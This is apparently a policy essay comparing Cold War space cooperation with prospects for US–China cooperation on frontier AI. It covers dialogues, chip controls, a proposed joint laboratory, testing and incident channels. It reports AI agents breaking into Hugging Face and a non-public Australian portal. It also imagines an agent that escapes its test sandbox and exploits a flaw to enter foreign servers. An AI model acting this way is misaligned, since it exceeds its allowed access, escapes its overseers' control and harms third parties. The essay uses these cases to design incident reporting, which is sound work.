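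**Visibly equal benefits helped only in prestige projects.** The Soviets cared about looking equal in Apollo–Soyuz, when the two crews shook hands on television. But they accepted Cospas-Sarsat, a rescue system that at first saved only other countries' citizens, probably because few people saw it as a contest.

**The best candidate for a necessary condition is that the United States did not fear being overtaken.** It had already won the race to the Moon before Apollo–Soyuz, had little to lose from cooperating on distress beacons, and was far richer than Russia when they built the space station. It fears losing its lead to China, and the two countries have no large joint project. Shuttle–Salyut is an intermediate case, because Carter's advisers thought the Soviets were well behind but worried about what they might learn from the Shuttle.

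**A single accountable agency was neither necessary nor clearly helpful.** NASA had no real Soviet counterpart in 1975, and Apollo–Soyuz still flew. Shuttle–Salyut failed with much the same organisations behind it. It seems to have helped that Apollo–Soyuz had two technical directors, Glynn Lunney and Konstantin Bushuyev, who could get answers from their own side.

**The large crewed projects needed support from national leaders to start.** Nixon and Kosygin approved Apollo–Soyuz, and Clinton and Yeltsin backed the station. COSPAS–SARSAT, which was small, needed only their permission. Once a project was running, it could continue even if the leaders disliked each other intensely, as long as neither ordered it to stop. A president's support was not enough, however. Obama and Hu endorsed talks on human spaceflight, but Congress ended them.

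### How much five cases can support

A single success without a condition is enough to show that the condition is not always necessary. The station succeeded without a clean interface, and COSPAS–SARSAT succeeded without equal benefit. But five cases are too few to establish that any condition is necessary. Six conditions that can each be present or absent give 2⁶ = 64 combinations, and five cases cover at most five of them. The two failures also differ from the successes in several ways at once, so Shuttle–Salyut might have failed because of American fears, Soviet trials, delays to the Shuttle or all three.

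The cases are not independent either. Apollo–Soyuz produced the docking gear and some of the working habits that later helped Shuttle–Mir, and the United States led all of the projects. Choosing different cases could change the result. For example, adding France's work with the Soviet Union would strengthen the argument about fear.

The reasoning can also become circular, because anyone who knows that a project succeeded can easily conclude that its leader was not afraid. Any test for fear must use evidence from before the decision, such as Brzezinski's warnings about technology transfer or the budgets and launch records of the two programmes.

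A counterexample to the claim about fear would be a large project that a leading state accepted and continued despite fearing that its rival would use it to get ahead. BeiDou's entry into COSPAS–SARSAT doesn't qualify because, although BeiDou competes with the American GPS, relaying distress signals does not make it a better navigation system. Clayton Swope's docking test might not qualify either, if he is right that it would teach China nothing new. A joint Moon landing with China would qualify if the United States agreed to it while still racing to get there first. Kennedy proposed something similar to the Soviet Union in 1963, when neither country was sure of winning, but nothing came of it.

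## What the United States and China have discussed on AI

The United States and China have no joint AI project to compare with the five space cases. Their officials have exchanged views on the risks of AI since 2024, and their presidents have agreed on a few principles and on a way to warn each other of accidents. Researchers from the two countries have met more often than officials have, and have put more in writing. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up an AI model, so anyone who copies them has the model. There is no public sign that either government has offered the other any weights.

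### The official record

| Date | Contact | Kind | What the two sides exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials met in Geneva | Talks | Views on AI risks |
| November 2024 | Presidents met in Lima | Agreement | A promise that humans will control nuclear weapons use |
| July 2025 | China proposed a world AI body | Proposal to all countries | Nothing between the two |
| May 2026 | Presidents met in Beijing | Agreement to hold talks | Nothing further known |
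| September 2026 | Trade negotiators discussed AI | Talks | Views, with no details announced |
| September 2026 | Presidents met in Washington | Agreement | A plan for a dialogue and an incident channel |
| November 2026 | Presidents met in Shenzhen | Agreement, by the American account | A promise to involve humans in military decisions |

The Geneva talks followed a promise Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had made in California the previous November. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round while Biden was in office.

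In Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that a human should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. In China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), the student Charlie Andrade points out that the statement was brief and non-binding. He also thinks it went further than anything the two countries had agreed on other shared problems in fifteen years, but this overlooks their joint climate announcement of 2014. Neither government was known to want a machine to decide on nuclear use, so they gave up little by agreeing, and neither can check whether the other keeps the promise.

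In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at a conference in Shanghai, and President Xi Jinping repeated the proposal at a summit in South Korea that autumn. During that trip, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed on a one-year trade truce. Yaqi Li wrote in *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (China Focus, 2026) that no bilateral framework for AI had followed, and that none might follow under Trump.

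A limited framework did follow. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that the May summit in Beijing produced an agreement to start new talks on AI safety. Officials held the first of these in September, during the eighth round of trade negotiations, and China's commerce ministry announced it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade negotiators meet often, which should keep AI on the agenda, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the safety talks.

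After Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, both governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet and the Chinese State Council's text, which match almost word for word. The main difference is that the American text uses the term "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on this term, but the Chinese text uses "AI".

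The incident channel is the most practical thing the two governments have agreed on, but they have explained little about it. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements do not specify who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. Whoever sends a warning may have to admit to a rival that its own model has gone wrong, and without an agreed threshold, officials can always decide that an incident is not serious enough to report. The Soviets took two years to explain the deaths aboard Soyuz 11 fully, and by then they had a planned joint flight with the United States to protect.

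### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

On 19 November 2026 Trump and Xi met again, in Shenzhen. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This would go well beyond the Lima statement, which covered only nuclear weapons.

Bessent's account leaves the scope of the agreement unclear. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he refers first to "any military decisions" that AI makes, then to autonomy in "major military actions", and finally to launching a "major military operation". The first wording could forbid a drone to choose its own target, while the last would allow it as long as a person had ordered the operation.

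*Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. It mentions no agreement on military decisions. The leaders of China, Russia and the United States also signed a declaration that day, which Xinhua published in full as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). They promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI, although the declaration would have been an obvious place to repeat the Lima promise. Until one of the governments publishes a text, the only evidence for the Shenzhen agreement is Bessent's account.

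It is also unclear whether the AI dialogue held its next round in November as planned. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" (quoted in *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). By early December, neither government appeared to have reported such an exchange. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

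### Meetings of researchers

Unofficial contacts began earlier than official ones and have been steadier. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and security in October 2019 and had held twelve rounds by the time of Li's essay. The dialogue's most tangible product is a glossary that gives American and Chinese definitions of the same AI terms side by side. The participants published it in August 2024 and updated it in January 2026.

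A second series, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, has brought together leading computer scientists from China and the West five times since October 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, they agreed on five red lines that no AI system should cross. One covered systems that copy themselves without human approval, and another covered weapons development. A session in Shanghai in July 2025 dealt with AI systems that deceive people. In March 2026, researchers from the Safe AI Forum, the American group that runs the dialogues, met Chinese scholars at Fudan University to compare their countries' rules for frontier AI.

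The participants exchanged definitions and knowledge of each other's regulations, and made joint statements. Li believes this work survived because private foundations pay for much of it, so neither government can end it by withdrawing support. He contrasts it with US–China climate cooperation, which depended on presidents and shrank when Trump first took office.

Independence also limits what the meetings can achieve. Li concedes that the Americans who attend them are mostly not the people who brief Congress on AI. Chinese participants tend to be closer to their government, which gives them more influence at home but makes it harder for foreigners to tell whether they are giving their own opinions. Li describes the cooperation as intensifying, and the number of meetings and documents supports him. He leaves open whether any developer built or tested a model differently as a result.

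He suggests that Washington should treat these meetings as a source of intelligence rather than a concession. The former officials in Chow's report similarly think the government talks could give Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Arnold Frutkin made almost the same argument for Apollo–Soyuz. But his argument relied on the Americans having already published most of their programme, whereas American AI companies keep their best methods secret.

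### The American case against sharing

The White House set out the American position in America's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025. The plan describes advanced computing power as a source of economic strength and new military capabilities, and concludes that the United States should deny it to its adversaries. It also directs agencies to promote American AI abroad and to counter Chinese influence in the international bodies that govern the technology. That September, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office (OSTP), told the United Nations Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI.

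In Shenzhen, Trump likewise opposed global rules that might constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Even when he agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Bessent argues that this lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using to break into computers.

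American officials are therefore willing to talk about accidents while withholding the means to build better models. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. The limits now also cover data centres in other countries where Chinese customers can rent computing power. The best chip China can buy with a licence is still Nvidia's second-tier H200. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute was unresolved after the meeting.

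Critics of this policy doubt that it can work for long. Brundage and Werner (2025), in *America First Meets Safety First*, accept that export controls have slowed China but say they only postpone its development of very powerful AI. They add that each tenfold increase in computing power brings much less than a tenfold improvement, so the United States cannot count on a larger supply of chips to keep it ahead. A supporter of the controls could reply that delay is worthwhile if the next few years matter most. Bessent reports that China is ordering few H200s while it tries to build its own chips, and guesses that China is many years behind. If he is right, the controls are gaining time but also pushing China towards self-reliance, the same mixed result that exclusion may have had in space.

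The Wolf Amendment, a product of the space dispute, is also a legal obstacle to cooperation on AI. It binds Kratsios's office, OSTP, as well as NASA, and Congress did not limit it to work on space. On a plain reading, OSTP would need a Wolf certification before it could spend money on a bilateral AI programme with China, but Bessent's Treasury would not.

### China's stated position

Chinese officials say they want more contact. After the Washington summit, a reporter asked Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, whether a dialogue between the two countries was enough of a framework for governing AI worldwide. He replied that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). He called for a "fair and equitable" global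 system and described the dialogue as an integral part of a stable relationship based on respect, fairness and reciprocity.

Given the complaint Chinese officials made in Geneva, fairness presumably includes access to chips, which is what Washington is least willing to grant. The preference for the United Nations also suits China's interests. A global body would give Beijing a chance to win support from developing countries, and its rules would most restrict the country with the most advanced models. Officials in both countries can sincerely fear AI accidents and still disagree over rules that slow the leader, with China preferring them and the United States refusing them.

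### Warnings, tests and joint research

Warnings would require the least sharing. Andrade wants a working-level channel, which he compares to the Cold War hotlines, for incidents involving military command systems that use AI. He thinks it would need only one official on each side with the authority to act. The channel the two governments have since agreed on seems broader, because Bessent describes it as covering serious incidents in general.

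Andrade's next step is for American and Chinese engineers to agree on common tests for dangerous abilities, using an international standards committee where they already work together. Developers would then test each new model against three red lines before release. The model should not be able to improve itself without human approval, help design weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks on its own. Andrade's precedent is civil aviation, where technicians agreed on measurements before governments agreed on what to do about them.

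Andrade argues that companies could evade tariffs by sending goods through another country but could not evade a technical standard this way. That is true, but a developer could still skip the test, run it carelessly or keep the result secret. He is more persuasive when he says that only about two dozen organisations in the two countries work at the frontier, so governments could at least ask each of them what it had done.

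Brundage and Werner expect the two countries to need a way to check each other's promises, probably by tracking the use of computing power. They point to the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, in which American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. But a training run leaves outsiders much less to detect than an underground explosion, which shakes the ground far beyond the border. Inspectors would probably need access to data centres, which neither government has offered.

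Joint safety research would bring scientists into regular contact. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that 88 people from 11 countries signed in 2025, already provides something like an agenda. Li wants Congress to ensure that American researchers do not have to avoid Chinese colleagues to keep their funding. But if the White House budget office's May 2026 draft rule on federal grants takes effect as the Washington Post described it, an American with a federal grant could find it very hard to study AI safety with a partner in China.

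### The proposal for a joint laboratory

The most far-reaching proposal is *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (2025), published in the online magazine *Lawfare* by Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, and Peter Salib, a law professor. They begin with the danger of a race. If AI can give one country unassailable military power, they argue, coming second could mean annihilation, so a country that is falling behind has a reason to attack before its rival gets that power.

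They reject disarmament because a country that gives up frontier AI also loses new medicines, scientific discoveries and wealth, whereas one that gives up missiles can spend the money on something more useful. They find sharing more promising because copying a model costs almost nothing, so the leader could let its rival catch up at once. But each side would suspect the other of handing over an inferior model and keeping a better one secret.

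Their answer is to make the shared laboratory the best in the world, so that each country knows it has the best model available. They imagine a merger of two leading companies, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, under the name OpenSeek. It would work like this:

1. The laboratory hires the best researchers from both countries, and both governments channel their AI investments into it.
2. It trains one base model.
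3. It adapts the model into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values.
4. The two countries divide the computing power for running the models roughly equally, since the same model is worth far less to a country that can run only a few copies.

In most joint projects, officials worry about what their engineers might reveal to the other country. Goldstein and Salib consider such leaks "a feature" because they want both countries to advance together. They also expect a joint laboratory to be more careful about safety, since neither country would have to cut corners to stay ahead.

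The country that is ahead in AI has a reason to refuse a joint laboratory. Suppose its AI is worth 10 to it and its rival's is worth 8, and the laboratory would bring both to 13. The leader gains 3 and the rival gains 5. That difference of 2 is the lead it gives up, however good the shared model is. In Grieco's formula with k = 3, the leader values the project at 3 − 3 × 2 = −3. Goldstein and Salib would say that this leaves out the benefit of avoiding a war. If that is worth another 10 to each country, the difference stays at 2 and the leader's value rises to 7. The case for the laboratory therefore depends on how dangerous the leader thinks the race is, and a government that expects to win may not think it very dangerous.

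Goldstein and Salib's own point about secrecy raises a harder objection, which is that each government could run a secret national laboratory alongside OpenSeek. They expect the joint laboratory to stay ahead because it would have the best people and the most money. But a secret laboratory would not have to match that effort, because it could start from its country's copy of the shared model and try to improve it using what its researchers had learned at OpenSeek. To rule this out, each government would have to inspect the other's data centres. If they could do that reliably, the two countries could promise to share their best models and check that they did, without merging any companies. The joint laboratory might still make cheating harder, because colleagues would notice if a country's best researchers stopped coming to work.

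The equal division of computing power is furthest from current policy. It would require the United States to supply chips to China or leave many of its own unused. US officials are currently trying to stop Chinese companies from even renting chips abroad.

None of these authors cites Apollo–Soyuz or the International Space Station. Goldstein and Salib infer from the 1985 Geneva summit that a common threat can bring rivals together. Reagan asked Gorbachev there whether their countries could unite against an alien invasion, and Gorbachev said they could. But the two leaders left Geneva still divided over Reagan's missile defences.

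Brundage and Werner draw a different lesson from space. They note that after Sputnik the United States competed hard for prestige while building institutions that other countries could join, such as Intelsat, which ran communications satellites. This is a good precedent for leading willing partners but a weaker one for working with a rival, because the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat for most of the Cold War and founded a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

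## Whether the space conditions could hold for frontier AI

OpenSeek, the joint laboratory that Goldstein and Salib propose, would deliberately break several of the six conditions because it aims to share the most sensitive technology either country has. Smaller projects have a better chance. The United States and China could agree on tests for dangerous abilities, a form for reporting accidents, or ways to check each other's claims about their models.

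### A docking ring for software

In 1972 the engineers agreed on the docking guides and latches and left the rest of each spacecraft to the side that built it. For AI, the two sides would need a specification that each can apply on its own without showing the other how its models work. The obvious candidate is a test protocol that sets the tasks, the computing power a model may use on them and the scoring method. Each developer would run the tests on its own model.

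Two commercial rivals, the leading American developers OpenAI and Anthropic, went further in the summer of 2025 and tested each other's models. Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025) reports that they used publicly available models, so neither company had to hand over its weights. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic teams up with OpenAI for security tests*, Anthropic judged OpenAI's o3 model better aligned with safety goals than its own models, but found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 easier to misuse in simulations.

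Government testers have examined a rival country's model too. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on simulated cyberattacks. They published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot was due to release the weights. They could run only a few tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, a problem that an agreed protocol might solve.

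Letting a rival question a model at length gives away part of what the model can do, because the rival can use the answers to train its own model, a technique called distillation. Docking does not carry this risk, since a crew that docks with another ship learns little about the rocket that launched it. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, which found Chinese organisations using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

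Each side could avoid this by testing only its own models, but then the other side has to believe the results. In principle, cryptography offers a way to check them without showing the weights:

1. The developer computes a fingerprint of the weights, a short number that would change if anyone altered the model, and gives it to the other side.
2. The developer runs the agreed test on its own computers.
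3. It then produces a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation showing that the model with that fingerprint gave those answers. The proof reveals nothing else about the weights.
4. The other side checks the proof.

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) suggests joint research on audits whose results outsiders can verify, but says the related methods for checking a developer's use of computing power are still at an early stage. Even a perfect proof would cover only the model a government chose to declare, and the government could still keep a stronger one secret.

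The interface also has to be tighter than in space, because a single leak can reveal far more. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Z.AI, another Chinese developer, designed its next flagship model with roughly 3 trillion parameters, or weights. At one byte each, the weights would fill 3 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in 40 minutes. By contrast, Soviet engineers needed years to build a relay satellite like the one they had seen NASA use.

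Ideas are even easier to copy than model weights. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", an instruction that greatly improved results on many tasks. Anyone who hears it once can use it. A country still needs chips to run whatever it copies, and once it has the weights, getting those chips is the main obstacle left.

### What rivals could share safely

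Bucknall and colleagues judge joint safety research by four risks:

- It may make AI more capable everywhere, including in harmful ways.
- It may help the rival's AI more than one's own, which is Grieco's relative gain.
- It may expose other secrets, such as weak points in a country's digital infrastructure.
- It may give the rival an opening for sabotage, for instance by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

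They apply these to four kinds of work:

| Area | What could go wrong | A safer version |
|---|---|---|
| Verification of claims about AI | Inspectors see how a data centre protects itself, or a partner builds in a way to fake compliance | Open-source tools, with rewards for finding flaws |
| Protocols and best practices | A country writes its own interests into the standard | Agreement on methods that both sides already know |
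| Shared infrastructure | A partner uses the computers or software to build stronger models | General software for running tests |
| Evaluations of models | A partner learns how to bring out a model's full ability | Tests for false or biased answers |

Bucknall and colleagues consider cooperation on verification and protocols less challenging than cooperation on infrastructure and evaluations, though they do not rule out any of the four. Proving how much computing power a developer used does not make a model better, and partners who write protocols based on what both already know reveal little to each other.

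The ranking is based on reasoning about each area, not on a count of actual leaks, and it leaves out the benefits. This omission is serious because the safest projects may also be the least useful. The common tests that Charlie Andrade wants are the most sensitive kind of evaluation, since testers might have to share what they know about weapons or about how to get the most out of a model. Two governments could exchange tests for biased answers much more easily, but biased answers are unlikely to start a war.

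Giving a rival safety technology has a Cold War precedent. In the early 1960s the United States shared with the Soviet Union the basic designs of permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authority. American officials could explain the early versions without revealing weapons secrets, and adding a lock did not make a bomb more powerful. AI safety methods are often harder to separate from the product. For example, developers train models on people's ratings of their answers, which makes the models both safer and more useful.

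### Who would look good

Test results easily become a ranking. In the British and American trial, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, while the best American models reached 28.5. Chinese officials would have little reason to join a project that regularly published such figures. The two governments could agree to announce only whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, which would hide most of the difference. But a model usually becomes dangerous by becoming more capable, so even these announcements could turn into a contest if one country's models crossed the threshold first.

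A country that reports AI incidents more honestly may look worse than one that reports fewer. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists incidents from the summer of 2026 involving OpenAI's agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own. The agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used a German software wiki as a message board and entered a non-public Australian portal for Medicare statistics. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of such activity. If Chinese developers reported far fewer incidents, outsiders could not tell whether their agents had behaved better or the companies had disclosed less.

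The rescue satellites suggest that governments can accept an imbalance when few people see the work as a competition. If AI incident reports were confidential, far fewer people would see them. But neither government would get credit for being open, so both would have to value the warnings for their own sake.

### A lead of a few months

Most measures put the best Chinese models about half a year behind the best American ones. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one index, found an average gap of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, ranging from four to 14. In spring 2026 CAISI placed the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 eight months behind and thought the gap was widening, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*. Kimi K3 narrowed the gap in July, to at least four months and probably six by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's estimate in *On Kimi K3*.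 Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3, came out on 23 October. A commenter on *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (Abu Baker, 2026) noted that an American model had first passed K3.1 Pro's score on Epoch's index on 23 April, six months earlier.

*China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, instead reports a performance gap of around 3 percent, the lowest on record. This need not contradict the other figures, because a small difference in score can represent several months of work. Epoch AI reports that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, trailed the best closed ones by an average of 8 points on its index, or about four months. Eight points is about 5 percent of Kimi K3.1 Pro's score of 162 on that index.

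NASA had a more secure lead in 1972. Americans had walked on the Moon, and no later Soviet success could change who had done it first. AI has no agreed finish line, and a model that leads in April may be ordinary by October. Mowshowitz writes that "the months are denser now", so a six-month lead contains more progress than it used to.

K3 worried American officials. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that they had taken comfort in estimates of a US lead of six to 12 months. K3 then beat leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (writing the parts of a website that users see). Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reports that the next day David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, warned that the United States was in danger of losing the race. Sacks was also arguing for light regulation, so he had a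 reason to stress the danger.

Within a week, CAISI and its British partner found that K3 was well behind on cyberattacks. They gave it 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and it never took full control. The most capable models did so in an average of 20 cases. By Robert Powell's reasoning, this result should have mattered more to Washington than website coding, because it concerns what a rival could do in a conflict. But if one coding test can alarm a government, that government is unlikely to feel as safe as NASA did.

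Parrack thinks the United States has more to rely on than a lead of a few months. He estimates that it has about nine times as much computing power as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart, which he estimates might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. The rest of the advantage would go into running more copies of finished models. If China has one unit of computing power and uses half for research, it has half a unit left to run models. The United States could use the same amount for research and have 8.5 of its nine units left to run models, 17 times as much as China.

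But Parrack also calls the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can distil American models, steal their weights or copy the methods used to build them. A government that is well ahead can therefore still have good reason to fear contact with its rival.

tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, suggest a useful distinction. They separate what Chinese developers achieve with their own chips, researchers and data from what they derive from the United States, through distillation, smuggled chips or espionage. A joint project that adds nothing to what China derives from the United States should not help it overtake. American officials who worry about the race as a whole could therefore still accept an exchange of accident reports, provided that the reports do not teach China how to build better models.

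### Companies that own the technology

NASA could decide what to do with Apollo because the agency owned it. CAISI has no such control over an American model, so it cannot promise Beijing a test result or an accident report unless the developer agrees.

Developers have cooperated a good deal with governments. CAISI and the British institute tested closed American models with their safeguards switched off, which presumably required the companies' help. The space cases suggest that having a technical director on each side who can get answers matters more than having a single agency on each side. Because so few organisations work at the frontier, an American official could plausibly know whom to call at each domestic company.

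China may have the beginnings of a counterpart. Bucknall and colleagues mention a think tank under the industry ministry that has collected voluntary safety commitments from several leading Chinese developers. But collecting commitments is a much weaker role than being able to demand a company's records immediately after an accident.

Private ownership makes prompt reporting harder. A company that admits an accident may face lawsuits and lose customers. If it knows that Washington will pass the report to Beijing, it has another reason to decide that the incident was not serious. The American office would need the legal power to require reports, and the companies would need a chance to remove trade secrets before the reports left the country.

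### What the leaders would have to change

Trump and Xi have already agreed to set up an incident channel. To make it work, they would have to name an office on each side and set a threshold for reporting. It would be best to do this before the next serious accident, while neither government knows which of them will have to admit to one first.

Xi would have to let Chinese officials admit faults to a foreign government within days, and accept an exchange of warnings without getting advanced chips in return. Trump would have to treat warnings as separate from the AI race, which is difficult while advisers such as Sacks say the survival of American dominance depends on that race. Congress would also have to agree, since it ended the last presidential plan for talks with China on a sensitive technology.

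Both governments would also have to keep this cooperation separate from their other disputes. If Washington used a Chinese accident report to justify new chip restrictions, Beijing would have good reason to stop sending them. If Beijing stopped reporting whenever tariffs rose, Washington could not rely on the channel when it was most likely to need it. Adding other countries could help, as it did with the rescue satellites. Britain already tests models with CAISI, and other countries whose computers AI agents might enter would have an interest in joining.

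### Reporting an agent that got out

Suppose that an American company is testing an unreleased model as an agent. The agent gets out of its test environment, finds an unknown flaw in a common file-transfer program and uses it to enter servers in several countries, including one at a university in Shanghai. The company's staff notice after nine hours and shut the agent down. With a shared reporting format, the next steps might be these:

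1. The company tells CAISI within 24 hours and gives it the full record of what the agent did.
2. CAISI compares the event with the agreed threshold. An agent that enters computers abroad without permission would clearly meet it.
3. CAISI fills in the shared form, and the company checks it for trade secrets.
4. CAISI sends the form to its Chinese counterpart, which warns the university.
5. The university disconnects the server, looks for anything the agent left running and reports back through the same channel.
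6. A month later, CAISI sends a short account of the cause and the remedy.

Bucknall and colleagues say that any such protocol would have to specify what information goes to whom, and which types and sizes of incident count. In this case, the form might divide the information as follows:

| Subject | What crosses the border | What stays at home | What China could infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | When the agent entered and left the Chinese server | How the company's alarms work | How quickly the company notices a runaway agent |
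| Behaviour | The agent left its test environment and entered outside computers | The full record of its commands and reasoning | Roughly how capable the model is |
| Method | The name of the flawed program and how to block the attack | The working attack code | Where to look for the flaw |
| Model | "Unreleased general model" | Its name, size, weights and training | That a new model is in testing |
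| Cause | The test environment allowed an outside connection | The design of that environment | A mistake that other laboratories may have made |

The method the agent used to get in is the most dangerous entry to share. The university needs to know which program to block, but Chinese intelligence could use the same information to search for the flaw and attack anyone who had not yet patched it. CAISI could reduce this risk by sending the server's address immediately, so that the university could disconnect the server, and waiting to name the program until its maker had a fix ready. The university would then go several days without knowing the method.

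A series of reports would reveal more than a single report. Suppose that Chinese developers see one serious incident in every 100,000 agent runs, and that Washington sends 30 reports in three months. If American agents misbehave at the same rate, China could estimate that they had made 3 million runs. The two countries' true rates might differ tenfold, so the estimate would be poor, but an intelligence service would probably still make it. The governments could make such estimates less reliable by reporting only incidents that affected the other country.

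A government could also pass off a deliberate attack as an escaped agent. The university could partly check the account against its own records, which should match the arrival and departure times on the form but could not show whether someone had sent the agent. Without the channel, though, the Chinese would find an intruder from an American company on their server and have no explanation.

Each country should investigate its own failures, as the Soviets did with Soyuz 11. Loral's help with a failed Chinese rocket showed that investigating a fault jointly can leak sensitive information. Chinese specialists should be free to question CAISI's explanation but should not help the American company repair its model or its test environment.

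### The cryptography disclosure of December 2026

A real disclosure followed a similar division. On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the American post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the algorithms, and they withheld their methods and the exact dates of their discoveries, which could have helped a rival judge how capable their models were at the time.

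The two companies had gone to the US government first and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the companies and officials coordinated their statements after a week of conflicting warnings rattled markets. This is good evidence that private laboratories can work through a government when the matter is serious enough.

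Anthropic had been much more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use, so publishing them gave researchers results to build on at little risk to the public.

In December, people could protect themselves without knowing the details, because moving to the post-quantum standards was the right response whichever algorithm was weak. Both companies planned to move their own systems in the first half of 2027. A reporting form could likewise describe the remedy instead of the attack. That works only if there is a general remedy, and the university in Shanghai would have no remedy until it knew which program to block.

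Even the short announcement gave rivals valuable information. They now know that AI can find weaknesses in cryptography that people use every day, and that these weaknesses are not in the post-quantum standards. Anthropic and OpenAI evidently thought the warning was worth revealing this much, noting that "American labs are not the only research labs".

The announcement was public and needed no Chinese partner, so it is only partial evidence that a channel between governments could work. A private warning would require more trust, because a government that learns of a weakness first can exploit it before others fix it. Beijing might wonder whether Washington had done so before sending the warning.

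### What a ban on joint AI work could stop

A Wolf-style ban for AI would presumably bar federal agencies from spending money on bilateral work with Chinese organisations. It could keep a government scientist from discussing unpublished results with a Chinese colleague. The House Select Committee on China would consider that worthwhile because such conversations can pass on know-how that papers leave out. But in AI the most valuable know-how of this kind is in private companies, which a limit on federal spending would hardly affect.

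A ban also could not keep China from reading American papers or downloading open-weight models. Epoch AI puts the gap between open and closed models at four months, which suggests that much of a closed model's ability soon becomes available to everyone, although the methods behind it may stay secret for longer. The United States can also use Chinese models. Mowshowitz expected Kimi K3 to become the strongest open model once Moonshot released it, and American companies could then run it on their own computers.

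Joint research has also helped both countries. In 2015 a team at Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing introduced residual networks, a design that made it practical to train much deeper neural networks. Bucknall and colleagues credit the design with greatly advancing the field. They also found that in 2017 China overtook Britain as the most common foreign partner of American researchers on AI safety papers. Most American AI safety papers have no foreign author, so a ban on joint work with China would not stop the research, but it would end American researchers' most common foreign collaboration.

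Other restrictions do seem to slow Chinese developers. Anonymous sources familiar with the matter told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation had helped delay Z.AI's next flagship model, GLM-5.5. They also said Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to computing power abroad. Z.AI has also begun to adapt. The Business Times reports that in late November the company released a smaller model, which it says performs as well as models up to four times the size.

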